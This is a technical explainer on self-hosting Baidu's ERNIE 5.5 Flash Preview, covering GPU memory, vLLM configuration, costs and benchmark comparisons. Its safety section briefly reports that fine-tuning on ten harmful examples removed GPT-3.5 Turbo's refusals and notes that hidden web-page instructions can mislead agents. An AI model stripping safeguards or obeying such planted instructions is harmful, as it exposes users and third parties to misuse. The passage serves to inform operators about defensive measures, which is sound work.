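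| BF16 | 572 GB | 688 GB | too large | too large by 48 GB |

The BF16 weights would fit on eight GPUs but leave only 68 gigabytes for the KV cache and intermediate results. Sixteen GPUs are the realistic choice, and vLLM recommends the same number for the BF16 version of ERNIE 4.5's 300-billion-parameter model.

The 4-bit version usually needs four 80-gigabyte GPUs. Three have enough memory in theory, at 240 gigabytes in total, but the standard way of splitting a model gives each GPU an equal share of the attention heads, and 64 heads don't divide evenly by three. Two of Nvidia's newer H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, can hold the 4-bit version, and four can hold the FP8 version. vLLM's *MiMo V2 Flash* also recommends four H200s for a Xiaomi model with 309 billion parameters in FP8.

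#### Why the idle experts need memory too

All the experts have to be in memory because each token may go to different ones. If each layer picked its ten experts at random, the share of its 512 experts that a text had used after *n* tokens would be:

1 − (1 − 10/512)ⁿ

If routing were random, the model would have used 86% of its experts at least once after 100 tokens and 98% after 200. Real routing isn't random, and a text on one subject probably uses some experts much more than others. Still, a machine that loaded only the experts it needed would have to fetch new ones all the time.

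Fetching the experts from main memory or a drive for each token is possible but slow. In the 4-bit version, the experts for one token take up 2.8 gigabytes. A fast connection between a GPU and main memory moves about 64 gigabytes per second, which would limit the model to 23 tokens per second. A solid-state drive that reads 10 gigabytes per second would limit it to fewer than four. Keeping the most frequently used experts on the GPU helps, as does having the CPU run experts stored in main memory, so that their weights don't have to be copied to the GPU. A workstation with 256 gigabytes of main memory could therefore be enough for someone who accepts slow output, if the software supports splitting this model that way.

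Compressing the weights further, as volunteers often do with popular open models, would also save memory. The model would take 107 gigabytes at three bits per weight and 72 at two bits. The 2-bit version would just fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU, with almost no room for a cache, but quality usually suffers noticeably at two bits. The program used to run the compressed model must also support ERNIE's unusual attention layers.

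### Memory for the conversations

The KV cache needs memory in addition to the weights. A full context takes an estimated 7 gigabytes, which is small for a model of this size, and a conversation about the 400,000-token code repository takes 2.8 gigabytes.

The number of conversations that fit on the machine depends heavily on how the work is divided among the GPUs. In **tensor parallelism**, the usual method, each GPU holds a slice of every matrix and calculates some of the attention heads. But all the heads of an MLA layer share one stored list, so every GPU needs a full copy of the cache, and eight GPUs can hold only as many conversations as one of them has room for.

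The alternative is **data-parallel attention**, in which each GPU handles the attention for its own conversations and stores only their cache, while the experts remain spread over all eight GPUs. This avoids storing eight copies of the cache but takes some memory, because every GPU must hold all the weights outside the experts.

On eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, a program allowed to use 95% of the memory has 76 gigabytes per GPU. The FP8 version of the model takes up 43.4 gigabytes of that, by vLLM's figure, which leaves 32.6 for the cache. Data-parallel attention reduces the space for the cache to about 24.7 gigabytes because it requires additional copies of the roughly nine billion parameters outside the experts.

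| Length of each conversation | Cache for one | Conversations at once, tensor parallelism | Conversations at once, data-parallel attention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,048,576 tokens | 7.3 GB | 4 | 24 |
| 400,000 tokens | 2.8 GB | 11 | 64 |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.22 GB | about 145 | about 880 |

The real numbers will be somewhat lower, because the estimate leaves out the compressed entries of the other 37 layers and whatever the indexer stores. Baidu's description of the architecture doesn't give the size of an entry, so an operator would need to check how much room the program reports when it starts. Tensor parallelism is good enough for a small team, since even four GPUs with the 4-bit version have 26 gigabytes left on each, enough for nine conversations about the repository.

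Computing speed, as well as memory, limits how many conversations the GPUs can handle at once. Hundreds may fit in memory, but the GPUs have to calculate an answer for each, so everyone's answer gets slower.

### Setting up the server

vLLM and SGLang both load the weights, split them across the GPUs and answer requests from other programs. The vLLM project lists version 0.32.0 as the minimum for ERNIE 5.5 Flash. ERNIE 4.5 needed only 0.10.1, so a company that already runs the older model will probably have to update first.

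vLLM's *Ernie4.5 Text Model Usage Guide* gives a short command for running the older 300-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Adapted to the Preview, it would look like this:

```
vllm serve baidu/ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Preview \
  --tensor-parallel-size 8 \
  --gpu-memory-utilization 0.95 \
  --max-model-len 450000
```

The first line names the model, which vLLM downloads if it isn't on the machine yet. The other lines set the number of GPUs, the share of their memory that vLLM may use, and the longest context it accepts. The new model may need further options, so this example doesn't replace the instructions that come with the weights.

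#### Format and splitting

The 4-bit version is the sensible first choice for most users. It needs half as many GPUs as FP8, and Baidu's own service apparently uses the 4-bit experts too, since 雷峰网 lists them among the reasons for the model's speed on Qianfan. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers. On older Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200, software has to convert the weights to a larger format just before each calculation, which still saves memory but gains less speed. FP8 is a good alternative if eight GPUs are available anyway, especially if the 4-bit version makes mistakes in the user's own tests.

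BF16 is mainly useful for further training and requires two machines with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each. In the ERNIE 4.5 guide, the operator of such a setup first connects the machines into a cluster with a program called Ray, then starts vLLM on the main one. The GPUs exchange results in every layer, so a slow network between the machines would delay every token.

#### The context limit

A user who never sends more than 100,000 tokens should set the maximum length accordingly. The limit prevents a single request from taking the space of dozens of others, and vLLM won't start if the free memory can't hold even one conversation of the maximum length. The limit doesn't reserve memory for each conversation, because vLLM assigns the cache in small blocks as a text grows. When the cache is full, vLLM pauses some requests and later recalculates their cache, which users notice as a sudden delay.

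Both programs can also reuse the cache when several requests begin with the same text. This is probably the most valuable feature for the developer with the large repository, because the server reads the 400,000 tokens once and each further question adds only a few hundred. The repository has to come before the question so that every request begins identically. If a file changes, the server has to read everything from the change onward again.

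#### Drafting

Drafting several tokens at once is optional. For ERNIE 4.5, the operator sets it with `--speculative-config`. jia.je's *llm local serving*, a collection of working commands on a personal website, gives example settings for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The model drafts one token before each check in the vLLM example and three in the SGLang example, where the program checks four positions together, including the token that the full model supplied. ERNIE's drafter may need a different method name.

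It makes sense to start without drafting, measure the speed with typical requests, and then try one and three drafts.

The same examples include a setting for tool calls. A model calls a tool by writing text in a particular format, which the server has to recognise and pass on. With the wrong setting, the call appears in the answer as ordinary text and the tool doesn't run. Baidu trained this model largely for agent work, so the setting is worth testing first.

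Finally, an operator can compare the new server with Qianfan by sending both the same fifty or so requests. Small differences in wording are normal. If the server's answers are clearly worse, the likely cause is the set-up: the wrong conversation format, outdated software or a faulty calculation in one of the new attention layers.

#### Chinese chips

Baidu has run and tuned ERNIE 5.5 Flash on its Kunlun P800 processors, so the model isn't tied to Nvidia hardware. Companies outside Baidu would need a plugin that connects vLLM to these chips, which Baidu has written. Baidu Geek Talk's *How Baidu’s vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin Powered MiMo Flash V2 on Kunlun XPU* describes how two Baidu teams used the plugin to get Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter model running on the P800 within two days, with results that matched those on GPUs.

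Part of the difficulty was that Xiaomi's two kinds of attention layer store entries of different sizes. ERNIE also has two kinds of layer, so the plugin already handles one of its problems. But ERNIE also has an indexer and compressed entries for 128 tokens, which Xiaomi's model lacks, and each chip needs its own fast programs for these. Two days with Baidu's engineers is also a poor guide to how long another company would need.

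### Training the model further

紫牛新闻 mentions adapting the model to particular fields as one of the uses of the open weights. Training takes far more memory than answering questions. For every parameter, a typical set-up with the Muon optimiser stores the weight and its gradient in two bytes each, plus a precise copy of the weight and Muon's running record in four bytes each:

286 billion × (2 + 2 + 4 + 4) bytes ≈ 3.4 terabytes

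That equals the memory of 43 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results from the training texts. In practice, 64 GPUs would be more likely.

Most companies will prefer a method such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. These matrices often have less than 1% as many parameters as the model, so their gradients and the optimizer's running records take up little memory. The original weights still have to be in memory, and sixteen GPUs should be enough to hold them in BF16. LoRA works well for teaching a model a style, a document format or a company's coding conventions, but less well for teaching it a large body of new facts.

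### What it costs

On Qianfan, input and output have different prices, and both are lower outside busy hours. 钛媒体 gives the prices per million tokens at the launch on 11 November:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---:|---:|
| Peak hours | 2 yuan | 8 yuan |
| Off-peak hours | 1 yuan | 4 yuan |
| Peak hours with the temporary 50% discount | 1 yuan | 4 yuan |
| Off-peak hours with the discount | 0.5 yuan | 2 yuan |

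Eight yuan is a little over one US dollar. The model used about 46,000 tokens to program a personality quiz for 钛媒体. Those tokens would cost at most 0.37 yuan, which assumes that all of them were output at the peak price.

A machine costs the same per hour whether it is busy or not. Self-hosting becomes cheaper than the API when the machine processes more than this number of tokens:

break-even (million tokens per hour) = cost of the machine per hour / API price per million tokens

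Rental prices for GPUs vary a good deal between providers and change quickly. As an assumption for the calculation, take 15 yuan, or about two dollars, per hour for one 80-gigabyte GPU. Eight GPUs then cost 120 yuan per hour. If only output counted, the machine would have to write:

| API price for output | Break-even per hour | Per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 yuan (peak) | 15 million tokens | 4,170 tokens |
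| 4 yuan (off-peak, or peak with discount) | 30 million tokens | 8,330 tokens |
| 2 yuan (off-peak with discount) | 60 million tokens | 16,670 tokens |

Running the 4-bit version on four GPUs halves the cost and all the break-even numbers. These figures are proportional to the rental price.

One person can't come close to these amounts. A single conversation running nonstop at 200 tokens per second produces 720,000 tokens per hour, which cost 5.76 yuan at the peak price. Renting four GPUs for the same hour costs 60 yuan, about ten times as much. Reaching 4,170 tokens per second would take at least 21 such conversations at once. A well-tuned machine with eight GPUs can plausibly generate that many for a model with 14 billion active parameters, but only by handling many requests at once, which makes each one slower than it would be alone.

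If the company rents the machine for 24 hours a day but people use it for only eight, the speed needed during those eight hours to break even triples to 12,500 tokens per second. The company could rent the machine only during working hours, but loading the weights takes time and a GPU may not be available every morning.

#### Long inputs change the result

Most real requests also contain input, and agents in particular read much more than they write. If there are *r* input tokens for every output token, the break-even formula becomes:

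million output tokens per hour = cost per hour / (output price + *r* × input price)

With ten input tokens for each output token, the API charges 8 + 10 × 2 = 28 yuan for every million output tokens. The eight GPUs then break even at 4.3 million output tokens per hour, or about 1,190 per second, while also processing 11,900 input tokens per second. Input is much faster to process than output is to generate, because the machine processes many prompt tokens together. Self-hosting therefore compares better with the API for this kind of work than it does for chat.

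The difference is largest when the input repeats. Suppose an agent asks 100 questions about the 400,000-token repository and gets answers of 2,000 tokens each. At peak prices, sending the repository 100 times costs 80 yuan, and the answers cost 1.60 yuan. The same 81.60 yuan would rent the eight GPUs for 41 minutes. If the company's server caches the repository, it reads those 400,000 tokens only once. Writing all the answers one after another takes 17 minutes at 200 tokens per second, so even this single agent would finish well within the 41 minutes if the server reached that speed.

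Many API providers charge much less for input that their servers have already processed. 钛媒体 lists no such price for the Preview, but if Baidu offers one, most of this advantage disappears. The launch discount alone reduces the API cost of the example to about 41 yuan, which is the cost of 20 minutes of machine time.

Buying the hardware may lower the hourly cost. If a server with eight GPUs cost two million yuan and lasted four years, it would cost 57 yuan per hour, plus perhaps seven for electricity. These prices are also assumptions, and they exclude the wages of the people who maintain the server. The buyer also bears the risk that a better model comes out in six months and needs different hardware.

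Many users may get the best offer from a cloud provider other than Baidu. The Apache 2.0 license allows any provider to run the Preview and sell access to it, and a provider with thousands of customers can keep its GPUs busy. Competition from these providers also limits how much Baidu can raise its price.

### Reasons other than price

A company that runs the model itself doesn't have to send its code, contracts or patient records to Baidu. This matters most to companies outside China whose rules or customers forbid them to send such data there, but a Chinese bank may have similar obligations to its customers. The model can also run on a network without an internet connection. An agent with web tools can still send data out, so hosting the model locally protects the data only if the operator also limits those tools.

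Self-hosting also lets the operator keep the same model indefinitely, whereas a cloud provider usually replaces a preview version eventually. A research group that wants to repeat an experiment in two years, or a company whose product depends on exact output formats, needs the old weights. Baidu can also change the files on Hugging Face, so the operator should save a copy or specify the exact revision when downloading.

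Local Model Watch lists the format of the weight files as safetensors, which stores only numbers and can't run a program when someone opens it. But some models come with additional program code. The command for the ERNIE 4.5 base model includes the option `--trust-remote-code`, which lets vLLM run code from the download page. If the Preview needs this option in a particular set-up, a company with sensitive data should read the code before running it.

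### Safety

People who host the model themselves also take over responsibility for its safety. On Qianfan, Baidu can filter requests and answers, block a customer or replace the model. The downloaded weights don't include any filters that Baidu runs there.

Baidu's publicity for the release is about what the model can do. The 13 results that Local Model Watch reproduces from the model card cover programming, office work, tool use and reasoning. None measures how often the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, or whether a hidden instruction on a web page can mislead it. TechNode and 紫牛新闻 also mention no safety tests in their reports on the weights. An operator should therefore check the model card for results in these areas and run safety tests before giving the model access to anything important.

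European law probably doesn't require much more from Baidu. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test for severe dangers, and it presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Pre-training ERNIE 5.5 Flash took an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁴, a little over a quarter of that threshold. In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public have their own duties, including a security assessment for many services, so a company that puts the Preview into a public chatbot there can't simply rely on what Baidu has done.

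The most useful precautions for agents lie outside the model. The operator can run an agent in an isolated environment, give it access to only the folders it needs, and require a person's approval before it deletes files or sends messages. These limits still apply if the model misunderstands its task or follows a malicious instruction in a document.

Safeguards added around the model don't help against people who want to misuse it, because those people control their own machines. Further training can also remove a model's refusals cheaply. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They had to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the company can check the training data, whereas nobody can check what people do with the Preview's weights on their own machines.

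Baidu can't undo the release. If someone finds a dangerous ability or a serious fault in the Preview, Baidu can delete the files from Hugging Face and ModelScope and publish a corrected version. But copies people have already downloaded will still work, and Apache 2.0 lets their owners keep using and sharing them.

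## Baidu's benchmark results

Along with the weights, Baidu published a model card, a page that describes the model and compares it with rivals on 20 tests, most of them for agents. Local Model Watch reproduces 13 of the results, mainly for rivals with open weights. By these numbers, the Preview is nearly as good as Tencent's much larger Hy4 and a little better than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is about the same size as the Preview. But Baidu ran many of the tests itself, and one of DeepSeek's scores differs by 26 points depending on who measured it.

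### The rivals and their sizes

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the closest match in size to the Preview, which has 14 billion active parameters. 智东西 reports that the base model of the previous version, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters, and developers rarely change a model's size in a point release. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 18 billion.

Hy4 is far larger. Its preview version, released in August, had 770 billion parameters, 49 billion of them active (Tencent, 2026), and Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026) gives the same total for the final version. If the active count is also unchanged, Hy4 does about 3.5 times as much computation per token as ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview. Tencent published Hy4's weights on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026), shortly before Baidu published its own, so the two models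 still compete directly for users who want to download one.

GLM-5.3 is the full-size counterpart of GLM-5.3-Flash. The earlier GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, so GLM-5.3 is probably also much larger than the Preview.

### How to read the scores

Most scores are percentages, either of the tasks a model solved or of the available points it earned. The tests differ greatly in difficulty, so only scores in the same row are comparable. For example, the Preview's 36.4 on SpreadsheetBench is the best result in its row, but at least one other model beat its 87.4 on BrowseComp.

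Many rivals have two scores for the same test, the second marked with a star. The star almost certainly means that Baidu measured the score itself, while the unstarred score comes from the rival's developer. 雷峰网 explains the stars on Baidu's launch chart as 厂商自评口径, roughly "the vendor's own evaluation", which could refer to either company. But Baidu's table gives GLM-5.3-Flash an unstarred 63.4 on DeepSWE, and Hugging Face's *Add evaluation results* lists the same score from Z.ai's own model card, which suggests that the stars don't mark the developers' own figures. The Preview's scores have no stars, although Baidu measured those too.

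The dagger appears only in the row for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult exam questions. About one question in seven comes with an image, which the Preview can't read, so the dagger probably marks results on the text questions alone. Hy4's score has both a star and a dagger, which fits this reading because Baidu would have tested Hy4 on the same text questions as the Preview, even though Hy4 can process images. GLM-5.3-Flash's score has no dagger, so it may come from a different set of questions.

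| Test | What the model has to do | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Hy4 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks on a command line | 46.5 | 42.3 / 40.9\* | 44.4 / 42.4\* | 41.8 / 38.8\* | 35.8 / 37.9\* |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Solve programming tasks in existing software | 71.2 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Write a whole code repository from a description | 64.8 | 68.1 / 62.7\* | 65.8\* | 58.0 / 58.8\* | 56.3 / 57.5\* |
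| AutomationBench | Carry out business processes across several applications | 61.9 | 60.5 / 57.2\* | 56.2 / 55.2\* | 48.2 / 50.7\* | 48.8 / 48.7\* |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Do long assignments from banking, consulting and law | 64.2 | 69.8 / 43.9\* | 77.6 / 75.0\* | 56.6 / 59.2\* | 52.8 / 52.9\* |
| SpreadsheetBench V2 | Work on spreadsheets | 36.4 | 34.7\* | 34.5\* | 32.7\* | 31.5\* |
| OfficeQA Pro V2 | Find and calculate answers in a large document archive | 67.9 | 63.4\* | 63.8\* | 59.3\* | 64.4\* |
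| SkillsBench 1.1 (text only) | Use ready-made packages of instructions | 73.5 | 67.5\* | 77.4\* | 62.0\* | 65.4\* |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Combine many different software tools | 75.0 | 71.2\* | 73.1\* | 73.0 / 72.2\* | 78.5 / 76.8\* |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 87.4 | 80.3\* | 91.8\* | 77.8\* | 74.6\* |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions without tools | 46.4† | 44.0† | 46.7\*† | 42.0† | 39.9 |

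The other two of the 13 tests are AA-LCR, the long-document test, and CookieBench, a coding test. The Preview is slightly behind the best of these models on AA-LCR. On CookieBench, it scored 88.2, practically tied with Hy4 (88.8) and DeepSeek (87.9).

### Where the Preview leads

The Preview has the highest score on four tests: Terminal-Bench, AutomationBench, SpreadsheetBench and OfficeQA Pro. The last three test office work, for which Baidu did a lot of post-training. According to 东方财富网, the company built 300,000 workspaces with 10 million reference files for fields such as finance and law. Some imitate one person's folder of 10 to 100 files, and others imitate a company archive of more than a thousand. For programming, 雷峰网 reports more than 14 million tasks whose results a computer could run.

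The leads on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench are more convincing than those on SpreadsheetBench and OfficeQA Pro because they hold, though by smaller margins, against the scores that the rivals' developers published. On AutomationBench, the Preview is 4.7 points ahead of DeepSeek by Baidu's measurement but only 1.4 ahead by DeepSeek's. For the other two benchmarks, the table has only Baidu's measurements of the rivals. Using one tester for all the models avoids some problems, but Baidu knows its own model best and may have chosen settings that suit it, perhaps unintentionally.

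Small leads can also be due to chance. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the typical chance error in its score is about:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Version 2 of Terminal-Bench had 89 tasks. If version 4 has about as many, the Preview's score of 46.5 has a standard error of 5.3 points, and its 2.1-point lead over Hy4 amounts to about two tasks. The uncertainty in the lead may be smaller than this suggests, because both models are tested on the same tasks and testers often average several runs. Even so, a repeat of the test could easily put Hy4 ahead.

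The same caution applies to Toolathlon, where the Preview scored 3.5 points below GLM-5.3-Flash. The original version of that test has 108 tasks, so the gap would be about four tasks.

### Where it trails

On DeepSWE, the Preview scored 71.2, behind Hy4 at 74.9 and DeepSeek at 77.0. This is a weak result for a model that Baidu promotes for programming, because the test resembles everyday changes to existing software. But the rivals' scores all come from their own developers. On the four tests other than APEX-Agents where DeepSeek has both a developer's score and one from Baidu, Baidu's score was on average 3.0 points lower. A similar drop on DeepSWE would cut DeepSeek's lead from 5.8 points to 2.8.

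On NL2Repo-Bench, the order depends on whose score for DeepSeek is used. DeepSeek is 3.3 points ahead of the Preview by its own score and 2.1 points behind by Baidu's.

On BrowseComp, Hy4 scored 91.8 and the Preview 87.4, so the Preview missed about 50% more questions. The original test has 1,266 questions, which gives a standard error of about one point, so the difference is very probably real. Baidu measured Hy4's score itself, and any bias in its own favour would have narrowed the gap. The Preview scored 7.1 points higher than DeepSeek, which is closer to it in size.

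The model's largest deficit is on APEX-Agents, where it scored 64.2 and Hy4 scored 77.6. This is a little surprising, since the test covers banking and law, which are close to the fields for which Baidu built its workspaces. Hy4 scored 75.0 when Baidu ran it, which still leaves a gap of 10.8 points, so the different set-ups explain only a small part of the deficit.

### How one model can score both 69.8 and 43.9

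DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has scores of 69.8 and 43.9 on APEX-Agents. By the first, it is second of the five models and the Preview is third. By the second, DeepSeek is last and the Preview moves up to second:

| Place | With the developers' scores | With Baidu's scores |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Hy4 (77.6) | Hy4 (75.0) |
| 2 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (69.8) | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview (64.2) |
| 3 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview (64.2) | GLM-5.3 (59.2) |
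| 4 | GLM-5.3 (56.6) | GLM-5.3-Flash (52.9) |
| 5 | GLM-5.3-Flash (52.8) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (43.9) |

Such a difference is possible because an agent test measures a model together with its **harness**, the program that gives the model its tools and returns the results. The harness determines how many steps the model may take, how much of a long document it receives at once and what happens to older text when the context fills up. It also has to recognise the model's tool calls. For example, a task might require a figure from the 40th page of a contract. If the harness cuts the document off after 20 pages and the model doesn't request the rest, the model will fail however well it can reason.

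A model usually works best with the kind of harness its developers used in training. DeepSeek tested its larger V4-Pro model in its own harness, which it later released, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*. DeepSeek may well have done the same with V4.1-Flash, while Baidu used a different harness. Other differences could have contributed, such as a lower limit on the model's reasoning or a different program for grading answers.

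Baidu's set-up doesn't seem to be bad in general. It gave GLM-5.3 a higher score on this test than Z.ai reported, and almost exactly the same score for GLM-5.3-Flash. Across the whole table, Baidu's figure is lower in 13 of the 19 pairs of scores and higher in six, and apart from this case the two figures differ by only 1.9 points on average. The most likely explanation is therefore a problem specific to DeepSeek's model in Baidu's set-up. That would make 69.8 the better estimate of what the model can do, though a company whose agent software resembles Baidu's could get results closer to 43.9.

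Baidu at least published both figures, so readers can see the discrepancy.

### What the differences in size mean

Averages over the 13 tests give a rough overall picture. The first column uses the developers' scores where they exist, and the second uses Baidu's. If a test has only one score, both columns use that score.

| Model | Average with developers' scores | Average with Baidu's scores |
|---|---:|---:|
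| Hy4 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.3 | 62.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 58.9 | 59.0 |

The comparison with Hy4 is the most favourable to Baidu. Hy4 beats the Preview on eight of the 13 tests, but its lead in the average comes entirely from APEX-Agents. Without that test, their averages are level, even though the Preview uses less than a third as many parameters per token.

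The Preview beats DeepSeek's model on nine tests by the developers' scores and on 11 by Baidu's. Its lead in the average is only one point, and a different selection of tests could reverse it. Baidu chose the original 20 tests, and Local Model Watch chose the 13 from those. A programmer who mainly wants to change existing code could reasonably prefer DeepSeek's model.

The Preview beats GLM-5.3-Flash on every test except Toolathlon, often by a wide margin. It also beats GLM-5.3 on every test except AA-LCR, where GLM-5.3 leads only if the score from its developer, Z.ai, is used. The larger GLM-5.3 scores lower than GLM-5.3-Flash on several tests, including OfficeQA Pro and Toolathlon.

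### The distance to closed models

None of the four rivals is a closed model, meaning one offered only as a service. Baidu's launch chart of 11 November compared the Preview with a somewhat different group, and it suggests that other models do better on some of these tests. 雷峰网 lists eight tests on the chart. Six are in the table above, and the other two are DRACO, which tests research reports, and Agents' Last Exam.

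On that chart, the Preview came first only on AutomationBench and SpreadsheetBench. It was second on OfficeQA Pro, and 雷峰网 lists it as neither first nor second on Terminal-Bench. None of the four open rivals beats it on either of those last two tests, so unless Baidu changed its figures between the two publications, the chart must have included at least one stronger model, quite possibly a closed one. The Preview therefore ranks first on Terminal-Bench and OfficeQA Pro only among these open models.

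Closed models' scores on older versions of the tests can't be used to measure the gap between those models and the Preview. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 35.8 on version 4.0. There's AI For That's *Terminal-Bench Hard* lists OpenAI's GPT 5.5 at 82.7% in April 2026, and the harder test may account for most of the difference between that score and the Preview's 46.5.

Humanity's Last Exam has a similar problem. SuanNi's *Why the Human Turing Test Is No Longer Enough* puts the strongest Claude model of the time at nearly 65%, about 18 points above the Preview. But the Preview was tested without tools, and the Claude model may have had them. Z.ai's chart lists GLM-5.3-Flash at 55.3 on this exam, while Baidu's table lists it at 39.9, presumably because Z.ai's figure includes tools such as web search. A similar 15-point difference would account for most of the gap between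 the Preview and Claude.

The best available evidence comes from a test that Baidu didn't use. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on tax work, in which they have to investigate a client's records and find problems the client has overlooked. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the marking scheme:

| Model | Attempts passed |
|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.6% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 4.8% |
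| Gemini 4 Argon | 3.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.2% |

The first four models are closed. Hy4 Preview is Tencent's version from August, so the final Hy4 may do better. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview is close to Hy4 and DeepSeek on Baidu's tests, so it would probably also pass only one or two attempts in a hundred, compared with almost 11 for the best closed model.

The strict pass mark makes the difference look larger than it is. Suppose an assignment has 20 equally weighted requirements, so that an attempt may miss at most one, and a model meets each of them independently with probability *p*. Its chance of passing is:

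p²⁰ + 20p¹⁹(1 − p)

This gives 1.2% for *p* = 0.72 and 10.2% for *p* = 0.82. A model that meets 72% of the requirements would pass about as often as DeepSeek's, and one that meets 82% would pass nearly as often as Claude Sonnet 5.5. DeepSeek's model may still be good value for a user who checks and corrects every result. Neither model is reliable enough to be given the whole assignment, but Claude Sonnet 5.5, the closed model, would finish it correctly about nine times as often.

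## Outside tests and reception

Baidu produced most of the evidence on how good ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview is. The main outside evidence comes from Code Arena, a website where people compare web applications that two models built from the same request. In mid-November, users' votes gave the Preview 1,668 points, which placed it second among open models and fourth among Chinese ones. Journalists at two Chinese outlets also tried the model during launch week, mostly with good results.

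### How Code Arena ranks models

Arena, the company behind the site, was formerly known as LMArena. A user of Code Arena asks for an application, for example a text editor with a dark mode. Two models each plan the work and create and edit the files, using the same tools, while the user watches the results. The user tries both applications and votes for the better one, normally without knowing which models built them. Arena wants voters to consider whether the application works, how easy it is to use, how closely it matches the request and how well it is designed.

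A count of wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. LMArena's *WebDev Arena*, which describes the site's predecessor, explains that the ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model instead. This gives each model a score *s*, and the difference between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other. On the usual scale, which comes from chess ratings, the formula is:

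P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

The program finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, and B wins 60% of its comparisons with C. Each gap is then about 70 points, so A should be about 140 points ahead of C and beat it 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. Even a highly ranked model can therefore lose a fair share of its comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which led the old site, had an average win rate of 76%.

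The code behind the rankings is public. According to LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, it reweights votes so that models with few comparisons are treated fairly and calculates a margin of error for each score.

### What 1,668 points mean

Arena's board for web development had 391,241 votes on 90 models on 19 June, five months before the Preview came out. Arena (2026) also listed the models that offered the best performance for their price, meaning that no other model was both cheaper and better. The last column of this table applies the formula to a model with 1,668 points:

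| Model, 19 June 2026 | Score | Price per million tokens | Expected wins for a model with 1,668 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,654 | $40.00 | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | 1,593 | $3.65 | 61% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1,530 | $3.13 | 69% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 1,505 | $1.95 | 72% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1,471 | $0.76 | 76% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 1,432 | $0.25 | 80% |

The highest-scoring model always belongs on such a list, so Claude Fable 5 must have led the whole board in June. The Preview scored slightly higher in November and was far ahead of MiMo-V2.5, which is about the same size. These comparisons are approximate because Arena recalculates all scores as new votes and models come in, so the scale may have shifted in the meantime.

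The price makes the result more impressive. Even if Baidu charged its peak output price for every token, a million tokens would cost little more than a dollar. In June, the Preview would have been both better and cheaper than GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and MiniMax-M3, and would have displaced all three from the list.

By November, the Preview faced stronger competition. 钛媒体 listed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max among the Chinese models ahead of it and described them as having many more parameters. Three Chinese models ranked higher than the Preview, but only one open model did, so at least two of those three were closed. 钛媒体 didn't give the Preview's overall rank, which also depends on the American models.

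#### How certain the score is

Neither 钛媒体 nor 紫牛新闻, which repeated the score on 24 November, gave a margin of error or the number of votes. The margin can be estimated for a given number of votes. For a model that meets roughly equal opponents in *n* comparisons, the 95% margin is about:

± 1.96 × (400 / ln 10) × 2/√n ≈ ± 681/√n points

This agrees fairly well with the margins in LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026), a snapshot of the board from 9 January:

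| Votes for a model | Margin by the formula | Margin on the board |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,647 | ±17 | ±17 |
| 5,730 | ±9 | ±10 |
| 11,612 | ±6 | ±8 |

The model was in second place after 1,647 votes, but its margin of error was so wide that LMArena listed its possible rank as second to fifth.

The Preview's score may have been less certain than that, because 钛媒体 published it only a day after Baidu opened the model to developers. Between January and June, the board gained about 1,840 votes a day. Each vote compares two models, so each of the 90 models on the board would be in about 41 comparisons a day on average. Even at ten times that rate, a new model would have a margin of about ±34 points after one day. But model developers often give Arena access before launch, so the Preview may have had many more votes by then.

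The score in 紫牛新闻 does little to confirm the first report. New votes normally move a new model's score by at least a few points, so an identical 1,668 twelve days later probably comes from Baidu's launch text, not a new check of the leaderboard. The rank among open models can also change without new votes, when another model's weights are released. The Preview's weights weren't public yet when 钛媒体 reported its rank, and Tencent released the weights of Hy4 four days before Baidu released the Preview's.

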